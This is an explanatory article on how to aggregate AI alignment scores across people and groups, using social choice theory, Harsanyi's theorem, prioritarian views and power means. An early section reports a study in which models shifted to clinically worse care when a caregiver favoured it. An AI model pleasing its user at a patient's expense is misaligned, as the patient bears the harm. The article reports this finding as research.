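# Aggregating AI alignment across people and groups, and reporting how unequally it is shared

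## What an alignment score measures, and for whom

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to. An alignment score measures how well a system's behaviour fits what a given person, group or population wants. People want different things, so one system can score high for some and low for others. Reporting a single score for a whole population means combining many scores and deciding, openly or not, how much each person counts. Problems of this sort belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, which dates from the eighteenth century.

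### Aligned with whom?

We can't say how aligned an AI system is without saying with whom. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the economic term "principal" for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI system usually has several principals: the company that built it, the person using it, and people who never use it but are affected by it. It can serve one well and another badly, so LaCroix treats alignment as relative to a principal and as a matter of degree. One of his examples is predictive policing software, which forecasts crime from records of past arrests. Those records follow police activity more closely than they follow crime, so the software keeps rating districts that police patrolled heavily in the past as high-risk. The police may be content with such a system, but the residents of those districts have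 more reason to object and the least power to correct it.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. They imagine a developer who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The model does what he wants but harms people who never agreed to it, an effect economists call an externality.

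In medical conversations, the user's preferences can conflict with the patient's interests. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) covers 450 cases from eldercare, paediatrics and veterinary medicine in which a caregiver consults a model about a patient. The researchers held the facts about the patient fixed and varied what the caregiver preferred. When the caregiver favoured the clinically worse option, models switched to inappropriate care substantially more often than in neutral conversations. A caregiver might rate such an answer highly even though the patient would bear the harm.

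An AI system's stakeholders are the people whose interests it affects, including people who don't use it. Developers acknowledge both users and affected non-users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, calls for Claude to be helpful to the people it works with or on behalf of, "as well as ...". Practice lags behind such statements. According to *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of survey respondents said that their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people.

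### How people's choices enter training

The predominant way to fit language models to what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out the usual steps. Developers start with a model that already predicts text and train it further on a small set of good answers. They have it produce two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one, because people compare answers more reliably than they grade them. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response y a number r(y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which

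P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and when the gap is large, the one with the higher reward is almost certain to be chosen. Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In the last step, they train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model becomes unreliable at that distance.

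The formula doesn't identify individual annotators. Developers typically pool many people's labels into one dataset without regard to who gave them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooling treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a supposed common truth.

Pooled labels alone do not show whether annotators disagree with each other or each have only a mild preference. Suppose 100 annotators compare a formal answer with a casual one, and 80 choose the formal answer while 20 choose the casual one. The fitted gap in reward is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. If all 100 leaned mildly towards the formal answer, each choosing it four times in five, they would produce the same gap.

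The last training step can then magnify the majority's advantage. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of the formal answer by 4^β, where β is the strength of the push towards high reward. Starting from even odds, the model gives formal answers 80% of the time when β = 1 and 98.5% of the time when β = 3, so at β = 3 the 20 dissenters almost never see the style they chose. If the two camps are the same size, their labels cancel. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two users with opposite tastes, where the shared reward is roughly equal for both answers and satisfies neither user.

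With more than two responses, pooling labels still amounts to using a specific voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each response, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. It may be reasonable, but developers who pool labels adopt it without choosing it. Rawat adds that if the annotators are an unrepresentative set of contractors, the result does not reflect society's preferences.

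### Four kinds of individual score

Finding out whom a system suits requires a score for each person, written u_i for person i and scaled from 0 to 1. Researchers use at least four kinds of score, and the same person can have a high score on one and a low score on another.

The most direct use of preference labels is to measure how accurately a reward model predicts a person's choices. Researchers collect several comparisons from the same person, hold some back, and calculate the share of held-out pairs in which the model ranks the person's actual choice higher. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) measures the gain from personalisation as the difference in accuracy between a reward fitted to the user and rewards fitted to other users. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a model is informative only if it scores higher. On *Personalized RewardBench*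 (2026), a test of how well reward models predict individual users' preferences, the best frontier model stayed below 76% in every domain, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Accuracy is also limited as an alignment score, because a system trained with a reward model that predicts what someone wants may still behave otherwise.

Win share is closer to behaviour, because people judge what systems do. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models side by side and picked a winner or declared a tie. A model's win share is the number of points it would be expected to earn from one match against each of its 27 rivals, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Divided by 27, it ranges from 0 to 1. Participants gave an average of about five judgements each, and 28 models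 make 378 pairs, so the data are too sparse to compute a meaningful win share for one person. Petrova and colleagues estimate differences between demographic groups instead. Win share is also purely relative. Every point one model gains is a point another loses, so the average over all models is one half in any group, whether the group dislikes all 28 models or is delighted with them.

Surveys can be used to score people who have never used the system. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten models 47 questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and compared each model's most common answer to each question with the answers of 50,116 respondents. The score for one question is 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R, where a_p is the person's answer, a_m the model's answer and R the number of options. A person's score is the average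 over questions, and a group's score is the average over its members. On the questions that all ten models answered, the average for the whole sample ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 across models. The two furthest answers on a five-point question are four steps apart, so the lowest possible score on such a question is 0.2, not 0.

Other researchers compare the model with the group directly. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compare the full distribution of a model's answers with that of the group's. They object to giving a group one typical answer because its members disagree. To compute the score for n ordered options, *Speak vs. Know* (2026) adds up the absolute gaps between the two cumulative distributions, divides by n − 1, and subtracts the result from 1.

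This group-level score can be high even when no member of the group is well served. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a five-point question and half answers 5, and a model answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time. The two distributions match, so the group's score is 1. Under Wightman and colleagues' formula, however, each reply scores 1 for the people who agree with it and 0.2 for the rest, so every member averages 0.6 over repeated replies. Measuring how scores differ between people therefore requires starting from the individual version.

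Agreement and preference may both be poor guides to whether a system benefits people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. A score based on whether people took the advice would have been high. A welfare score compares a person's situation with a baseline, which here is how people fare without the advice.

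The baseline can also be the best the system could have done. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the average utility under the best possible policy divided by the average utility under the policy that training produced. Utility is a number for how much a person values a response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies the ratio to each group separately, using the best single mix of responses for that group as its benchmark. The inverse of the ratio is a score, so a distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of its benchmark. The score can exceed 1 because a system that recognises its users can give each of them different responses and so do better than any single mix.

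Comparisons alone can't determine such a score, because a choice between two answers may not show how much the person cares. Brodkey and colleagues therefore measured welfare from people's ratings of four coffees, which they kept out of the training data. Of the four measures, only welfare can capture harm to a patient or neighbour who has no opinion about the system, but it is also the hardest to collect.

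All four depend on records that link each judgement or outcome to the person it came from, or at least to that person's group. Many datasets omit this link. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2, a set of ratings for training reward models, was first released with only the mean of five annotators' scores, and the individual ratings came later. A mean doesn't show how much annotators disagree, since five ratings of 2 have the same mean as ratings of 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0. Each vote that Petrova and colleagues released records the two models, the winner, and the voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). That is enough for group scores. For individual scores, researchers also need many labels from the same person, and to see where people disagree they need several people to judge the same responses.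 Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built a dataset with both features, containing 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

Even good records capture only people's choices among the answers they were offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model offers only secular replies, labelling won't reveal the difference. They surveyed 15,000 people and tested 21 models, and found that the models' answers in English matched only 41% of human preferences. A score based on such answers may look acceptable even for people who never saw the reply they wanted.

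### Two models and a hundred people

A small example shows the problem of combining scores. A population has 100 people, 80 in group A and 20 in group B, and there are two models to choose from. Each person's score is the same as their group's.

| | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Model Y | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The models in the table can be compared by how well they align with the population overall and by how unequal that alignment is across groups. X has the wider gap between groups, 0.50 against 0.08, but the gap doesn't account for how many people are in each group.

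The two questions are separate. Imagine a third model that scores 0.40 for everybody. Replacing it with X would raise 80 people to 0.90 and leave the other 20 at 0.40. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement because at least one person's score rises and nobody's falls. But it also takes the population from complete equality to a gap of 0.50, which somebody who cares about equality for its own sake may regret.

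Pareto improvements are easy to judge because they require only comparing each person's score under the two models, without deciding whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Neither X nor Y is a Pareto improvement over the other, so this test leaves them unranked. Switching from X to Y lowers the score of each of the 80 people in A by 0.12 and raises the score of each of the 20 in B by 0.30, and switching back does the reverse. Korinek and Balwit make the general point that agreement among the members of a society yields only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

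A model that scored 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B would be a Pareto improvement on both X and Y, and everyone could agree to adopt it. If X and Y are the only choices, whoever ranks them has to decide how to weigh a loss of 0.12 for a member of A against a gain of 0.30 for a member of B. A rule that combines all hundred scores into one number, which economists call a social welfare function, sets that weighting, and different rules rank different models first.

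## The case for counting every person equally

The simplest social welfare function is the population mean, which is the sum of everyone's scores divided by the number of people. It gives each of the 100 people in the example a fixed weight of 1/100. Model X has a mean of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80, and model Y has a mean of 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.764. X ranks first, even though the members of B score only 0.40 under it.

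Ranking options this way is utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, and for a fixed population the total and the mean give the same ranking. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the early utilitarians gave little reason for adding up well-being. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each individual, but he never explained why. The economist John Harsanyi offered an explanation in 1955.

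### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. That is, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. He assumes the same of the overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for the population. Finally, he assumes a Pareto principle: if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

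These premises imply that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … plus a constant, where v_i is person i's utility and every weight w_i is positive. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) adds a condition that makes the weights unique for given utility scales. For each person, there must be two lotteries that differ in value only for that person.

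Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why the premises lead to a sum, using two people, Ann and Bob. Scale each person's utility from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let V(a, b) be the overall utility when Ann gets a and Bob gets b, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1. Now compare two ways of using a coin:

- Joint toss: heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0.
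- Split toss: heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b.

Under either toss, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Both tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking follows expected utility,

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b),

which simplifies to V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). The same reasoning works for each term. A utility of a means that Ann is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability a and the worst otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, the Pareto principle implies that V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). Writing w_A for V(1, 0) and w_B for V(0, 1) gives

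V(a, b) = w_A a + w_B b.

Someone who cares about equality can object to the coin tosses. If a and b are both 1, the joint toss always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while the split toss always gives one the best outcome and the other the worst. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. They could still accept it for outcomes that are certain, but that weaker principle doesn't rank X against Y.

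Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), it fails when people rank lotteries by their own differing beliefs. Small violations of the Pareto principle affect the result less, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the overall ranking then stays close to a weighted sum.

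### From a weighted sum to equal weights

Harsanyi's premises don't require the weights to be equal. A ranking that counts Ann ten times as much as Bob satisfies all of them. The weights also depend on the scales. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the ranking stays the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) therefore points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the sizes of different people's utilities can be compared.

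Karni and Weymark scale everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and treat differences on that scale as strengths of preference. They then add an impartiality premise that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and nobody else cares, the lotteries are equally good overall. Suppose switching lotteries raises Ann's utility by d and lowers Bob's by d. If their weights are w_A and w_B, the weighted sum of utilities changes by (w_A − w_B)d. The premise requires this change to be zero, so the two weights must be equal. Applying this to every pair of people makes all the weights equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the premise is a moral judgement, since it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

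Another of Harsanyi's arguments leads to equal weights more directly. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes it as a thought experiment in which people choose between societies without knowing their own position. Harsanyi held that they would consider every position equally likely and maximise expected utility. In the example, such a person would have an 80% chance of being in A, and so would expect a score of 0.80 from X and 0.764 from Y. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would look only at the worst position, but unlike Harsanyi's conclusion, this doesn't follow from standard decision theory.

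### Does the theorem add up welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen's complaint that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Harsanyi's utilities describe how someone ranks lotteries, but utilitarians want to add up how well off people are, and the two may differ. Weymark added that these particular numbers are only a convenience, since any increasing function of expected utility would rank the lotteries in the same order.

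The difference can reverse the ranking of X and Y. Suppose a person's alignment score u measures their welfare exactly, but everyone is cautious and ranks lotteries by the average of −1/u. They would prefer a certain score of 0.56 to an even chance of 0.90 or 0.40, although the gamble averages 0.65. Harsanyi's premises then require adding up −1/u instead of u. With equal weights, the mean of −1/u is −1.39 for X and −1.31 for Y, so Y ranks higher. Someone could therefore accept every premise, count everyone equally, and still reject the mean score.

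Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi, starting from the independent measure of welfare that Sen asked for. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, and assume this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The ranking is then both a sum of welfare and a weighted sum of Harsanyi's utilities. If welfare can vary enough between people, both can be true only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin concede is a weakness for a utilitarian. Their assumption about lotteries also rules out the cautious people in the example above, so a critic who thinks people are cautious in that way has no reason to accept it.

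Greaves instead questions whether there was ever a separate quantity for Harsanyi to miss. She compares well-being to the size of a cube. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. She argues that, similarly, people who talked about well-being before decision theory agreed on which lives were better but had no definite scale for how much better. On her view, Harsanyi made a vague term precise, and it makes little sense to ask whether his utilities are "really" well-being. She accepts the separate criticism that the theorem establishes only a weighted sum.

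Her reply is less helpful for alignment scores, because most of them already have a definite scale. Prediction accuracy, win share and agreement with survey answers are all calculated without asking anyone about lotteries. Researchers could test whether people rank lotteries by their average score by offering them a choice between a model that suits them moderately well and a gamble between a better and a worse one. Until they do, Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging something, but not necessarily these scores. In *The Sign Estimator* (2025), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias cite Harsanyi to justify average utility as the target for a reward model, but acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities describe outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem is about lotteries.

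### What comparisons can support

Another argument for averaging comes from the limits of preference data. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own rewards for responses. A developer who trains one policy (a rule for choosing responses) to serve everybody must decide how to combine the types' rewards.

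In the Bradley–Terry model, people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to all of one type's rewards doesn't change its choices, so we can't find its zero from any number of comparisons. Many ways of combining rewards depend on that zero. In this example, the last two rows describe the same preferences as the first two, with 5 added to all of type 2's rewards.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
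|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Response Q | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| P, after adding 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 30 |
| Q, after adding 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The sum is higher for P by 1 both times. The lowest reward and the product are higher for Q at first and then for P, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who used either of these two rules would get a different policy depending on an arbitrary choice of zero.

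Shirali and colleagues prove that the combination must be affine, which means a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. They require that moving the zero of any type's reward leave the gap between two combined rewards unchanged. The gap can then depend only on how much each type's reward differs between the two responses, and any continuous function with this property is affine. Cubing the weighted sum would also keep the order of the responses fixed when the zeros move, but it would change the gaps, which the trained policy depends on.

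The result assumes that the developer has only comparisons, that the same formula links rewards to choices for every type, and that the combined reward of a response depends only on the types' rewards for that response. It also assumes that rewards can take any value in some range. It does not rule out using the lowest score when scores have a fixed zero, as they do in the two-model example. A developer who knew how each type fared against a common baseline could also use the lowest reward unambiguously.

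The result does not require equal weights either, since a rule that gives one type all the weight is also affine. Shirali and colleagues choose the average over all users because they think weighting people unequally needs a strong justification. They add that a policymaker might have one, such as reducing inequality. Training on pooled labels does not generally achieve even the equal-weight average.

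### Estimating the mean from an unrepresentative sample

To count everyone in a population equally, researchers may have to give some people in their sample more weight than others. Suppose they recruit 50 people from A and 50 from B, although B makes up only a fifth of the population. The plain sample mean then counts each member of B four times as much as each member of A. That mean is 0.65 for X and 0.74 for Y, so Y appears to be better.

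Post-stratification corrects this. Researchers calculate the mean score within each group of the sample, multiply it by the group's census share of the population, and add the results. This recovers the population means of 0.80 for X and 0.764 for Y, so X again scores higher than Y. Equivalently, each respondent from A gets a weight of 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 and each respondent from B a weight of 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Petrova and colleagues use census weights in HUMAINE, their comparison of 28 models.

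The correction works only if the people sampled from a group resemble the rest of it. Suppose all 50 respondents from A are young, and the older half of A would score 0.70 under X instead of 0.90. The true mean for X is then 0.72, but the estimate remains 0.80. If older and younger people in A have the same scores under Y, Y is actually the better model by this measure. Researchers could also weight by age, but only if they had sampled some older people.

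Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the 50 respondents from A. If scores vary equally within the two groups, the estimate from these 100 respondents is about as precise as one from 74 people sampled in proportion to the population.

### Conflict between random pairs

A measure can also give everyone equal weight without scoring individuals. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random have conflicting goals. The agents can be people or AI systems, and every agent is equally likely to be drawn. For each pair, the researchers set a probability of conflict from 0, when the goals are fully compatible, to 1, when they exclude each other.

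If the 80 members of A share one goal and the 20 members of B share another that excludes it, the misalignment score is

2 × 80 × 20 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.32.

The score is 0 if everyone has the same goal. It is highest when the goals are equally popular. For k mutually exclusive goals, this maximum approaches (k − 1)/k as the population grows. This makes the score a useful measure of how divided a population is.

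The score of 0.32 is the mean of each person's rate of disagreement, so it doesn't show who bears the conflict. Each member of B disagrees with 80 of the other 99 people, or 81%, while each member of A disagrees with only 20, or 20%. The score would be the same if A and B exchanged goals. Kierans and colleagues can also weight each conflict by how much the agents care, using the square root of the product of their importance weights. But if one agent has a weight of 1 and the other 0.25, the result is 0.5 regardless of which of them cares more.

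The score also changes little with which goal an AI system pursues. If one system joins the population as the 101st agent, the score is 0.321 when it pursues A's goal and 0.333 when it pursues B's. The system conflicts with 20 people in the first case and 80 in the second, but it is only one of 101 agents, so most of the score still comes from disagreements between people. The mean individual score is better for comparing X with Y because it measures how the system itself treats each person.

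### The complaint from group B

Members of B may complain that X gives them 0.40 when Y would give them 0.70. A utilitarian would answer that the mean already includes this loss in full. If X is chosen over Y, B loses a total of 20 × 0.30 = 6 points and A gains 80 × 0.12 = 9.6. Someone who prefers Y would have to count a point for a member of B as worth more than 1.6 points for a member of A. Utilitarians see no reason to discount a person's gain because that person is already doing well.

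The mean also doesn't always favor the majority's choice. Y would have the higher mean if X gave the members of B less than 0.22. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which everyone values one of two answers at 0.5. 90% of people slightly prefer the other answer, valuing it at 1, while the remaining 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The majority's preferred answer would win about 56% of comparisons, but its average value is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

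A utilitarian developer may also have good reason to work on B's scores next. Greaves calls it a platitude that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Similarly, additional training data may do more for B than for A if developers have collected little from B. Raising every B member's score by 0.20 improves the mean as much as raising every A member's score by 0.05, so the developer should start with B if that takes fewer resources.

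Harsanyi's thought experiment is most persuasive when people don't yet know whom a system will suit, or when different groups lose in different decisions and the losses roughly balance over time. It is less persuasive to members of B if they lose every time, because they know which group they are in and A's larger total gain does not compensate them.

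## The case for giving more weight to the people served worst

Someone who sides with group B despite A's larger total gain has to believe that a point matters more when it goes to a person with a low score. Prioritarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls all give extra weight to people who are badly off, but for different reasons, and they disagree about whether inequality is bad in itself.

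### Why the badly served might count for more

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit uses these figures for how well off the children would be:

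| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian would choose the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, but allowed that other considerations might outweigh this. Parfit stipulates that each unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient is. The disabled child would therefore gain less from the city than the other child would from the suburb, so the familiar utilitarian point that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person cannot justify choosing the city.

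An egalitarian could choose the city because it leaves the children less unequal. Parfit's "telic" egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Parfit tests this belief with a world whose two halves don't know of each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. The gap can't cause envy or give one half power over the other, so anyone who still objects to it must think inequality is bad in itself.

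This view faces what Parfit called the levelling-down objection. Suppose a developer replaces model X with one that scores 0.40 for everyone. The members of A lose and nobody gains, but the gap disappears, so a telic egalitarian has to say the change is an improvement in one respect. Many people find that absurd. Egalitarians can reply that the change is still worse overall, because they also care how well off people are. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection is much less damaging than many philosophers have thought.

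Other egalitarians, whom Parfit calls "deontic", object to inequality because it is unjust, and they think injustice requires wrongdoing. On their view, B has a complaint against a developer who could have served its members better and chose not to, but not if nobody could have narrowed the gap.

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the lower the recipient's own level is. They don't object to the gap itself, so the members of B, at 0.40, would have the same claim to help if A did not exist, and levelling A down would not be better in any respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the usual formula, which adds up g(well-being) instead of well-being. The function g always rises with well-being, but more slowly at higher levels.

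We can't tell from a formula which of these reasons someone had for choosing it. The encyclopedia cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian and a prioritarian could therefore rank every pair of models the same way for different reasons.

Rawls's reasoning starts from a choice made without knowing one's place in society. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) presents it as a game in which one player designs a world and an adversary then chooses which of its inhabitants the designer becomes. The adversary will always choose the worst position, so the designer should make that position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. Maximin ranks Y above X because the lowest score is 0.70 under Y and 0.40 under X. It permits any gap whose removal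 would not raise the lowest score, so it doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself.

Harsanyi had people assume they were equally likely to end up in any position, which leads to the mean. Cousins gets rules between the two by limiting the adversary's power. If the adversary can at most double anyone's chance of being picked, the designer has a 40% chance of landing in B instead of 20%, and expects 0.70 from X and 0.748 from Y. Y has the higher expected value whenever the adversary can multiply people's chances by more than about 1.43.

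### The transfer principle

Economists express the shared idea behind these views as the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. Under this principle, transferring some amount from a better-off person to a worse-off person improves the outcome if the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. In the encyclopedia's example, moving three units from the first person to the second changes (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5). The second distribution is better by this principle, but a utilitarian is indifferent because both total 42.

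Nobody can transfer part of their alignment score to someone else, but developers can compare models with the same mean. A model that scored 0.85 for A and 0.60 for B would have a mean of 0.80, the same as X. Compared with X, the members of A would lose 4 points in total and the members of B would gain 4, so by the transfer principle this model is better than X. We can't use the principle to rank X against Y, because Y has a lower total. To rank those two, we need to know how much extra weight a low score gets.

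### The power mean

The most common way to set that weight is the weighted power mean,

M_p = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + …)^(1/p),

where the weights add up to 1. In the example they are the population shares, 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, in which scores are multiplied together, each raised to the power of its weight. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

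Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that a short list of conditions leaves no other options:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If someone's score rises and nobody's falls, the result rises. |
| Symmetry | Only scores and weights matter, not who has them. |
| Continuity | Very small changes in scores never cause a jump in the ranking. |
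| Independence of unconcerned agents | People who score the same under two models don't affect which ranks higher. |
| Independence of common scale | Multiplying everyone's score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. |
| Multiplicative linearity | Doubling everyone's score doubles the result. |
| Unit scale | If everyone scores 1, the result is 1. |
| Transfer principle | Pigou–Dalton transfers never make the result worse. |

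Monotonicity, continuity and the independence of unconcerned agents let us rank models by adding up a separate contribution f(u) from each person. Independence of common scale then restricts f to powers and logarithms. If we multiply every score by α, each u^p becomes α^p u^p, and the factor α^p can't change which sum is larger. With logarithms, the same change adds the same constant to both sums. Multiplicative linearity and unit scale put the result on the same scale as the scores, which gives the power mean. The transfer principle requires p to be at most 1.

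Cousins concludes that the power mean is effectively the only reasonable family. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) builds on this result and shows how to estimate p and the weights from a decision-maker's past choices. But Cousins's conclusion depends on its conditions, and anyone who thinks a person's rank matters will reject the independence of unconcerned agents. Independence of common scale also makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero, because the power mean depends on the ratios between them. Shirali and colleagues showed that comparisons alone don't provide that zero.

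### Why losses need the opposite range of p

Machine-learning developers usually minimise losses, such as the rate of errors, instead of maximising benefits. With losses, p must be at least 1. Suppose two people can have losses of 0.6 and 0, or 0.3 each. At p = 2, the unequal pair has a power mean of 0.42 and the equal pair 0.30, so the unequal pair counts as more harmful, as the transfer principle requires. At p = 0.5, the unequal pair's power mean drops to 0.15 and looks better, so a developer who minimised this number would have a reason to concentrate harm on one person. As p rises without limit, the power mean approaches the maximum loss, which is the counterpart of the minimum for benefits.

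Redefining a loss as 1 − u doesn't make the two approaches equivalent. Under X, the members of A score 2.25 times as high as the members of B, but B's losses are six times A's (0.60 against 0.10). Since power means depend on ratios, the priority they give B depends on whether they are applied to scores or losses. Cousins proves that, in general, only the ordinary mean and the two extremes remain equivalent when scores are converted to losses.

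He also tested the effect of p by training classifiers on a dataset with five racial groups to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. As p rose from 1 to 32, training losses generally rose for white and Asian-Pacific Islander people and fell for the other groups. Black people, who made up 9.64% of the data, saw improvement first, while Native Americans, who made up 0.96%, saw sharp improvement only at higher values of p. Some of the improvement did not carry over to new data, particularly for the smallest groups, because the classifiers had fitted chance patterns in a few hundred records.

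### Ranking the two models

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed reading these numbers as an "equally distributed equivalent", the score that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. When everyone has the same score, the power mean equals that score, so M_p is its own equally distributed equivalent.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 0.800 | 0.764 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.765 | 0.763 |
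| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Someone who uses the harmonic mean would consider X as good as a model that scored 0.72 for everyone. They would accept a drop of 0.08 in X's average score to remove the inequality. Atkinson's inequality index is the proportion of the average they would give up, which is a tenth for X. For Y they would accept a drop of only about 0.001, because its scores are already nearly equal.

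The geometric mean (p = 0) scores X and Y almost equally because of the weight it gives to B. At any p, a small gain counts in proportion to u^(p−1), so at p = 0 a small gain for someone at 0.40 counts 2.25 times as much as one for someone at 0.90. This difference in weight shrinks as the switch from X to Y raises B to 0.70 and lowers A to 0.78. Over the whole change, a point for B counts about 1.56 times as much as a point for A, just short of the 1.6 needed to prefer Y. At p = −1 it counts about 2.5 times as much. Y ranks above X once p falls below about −0.05.

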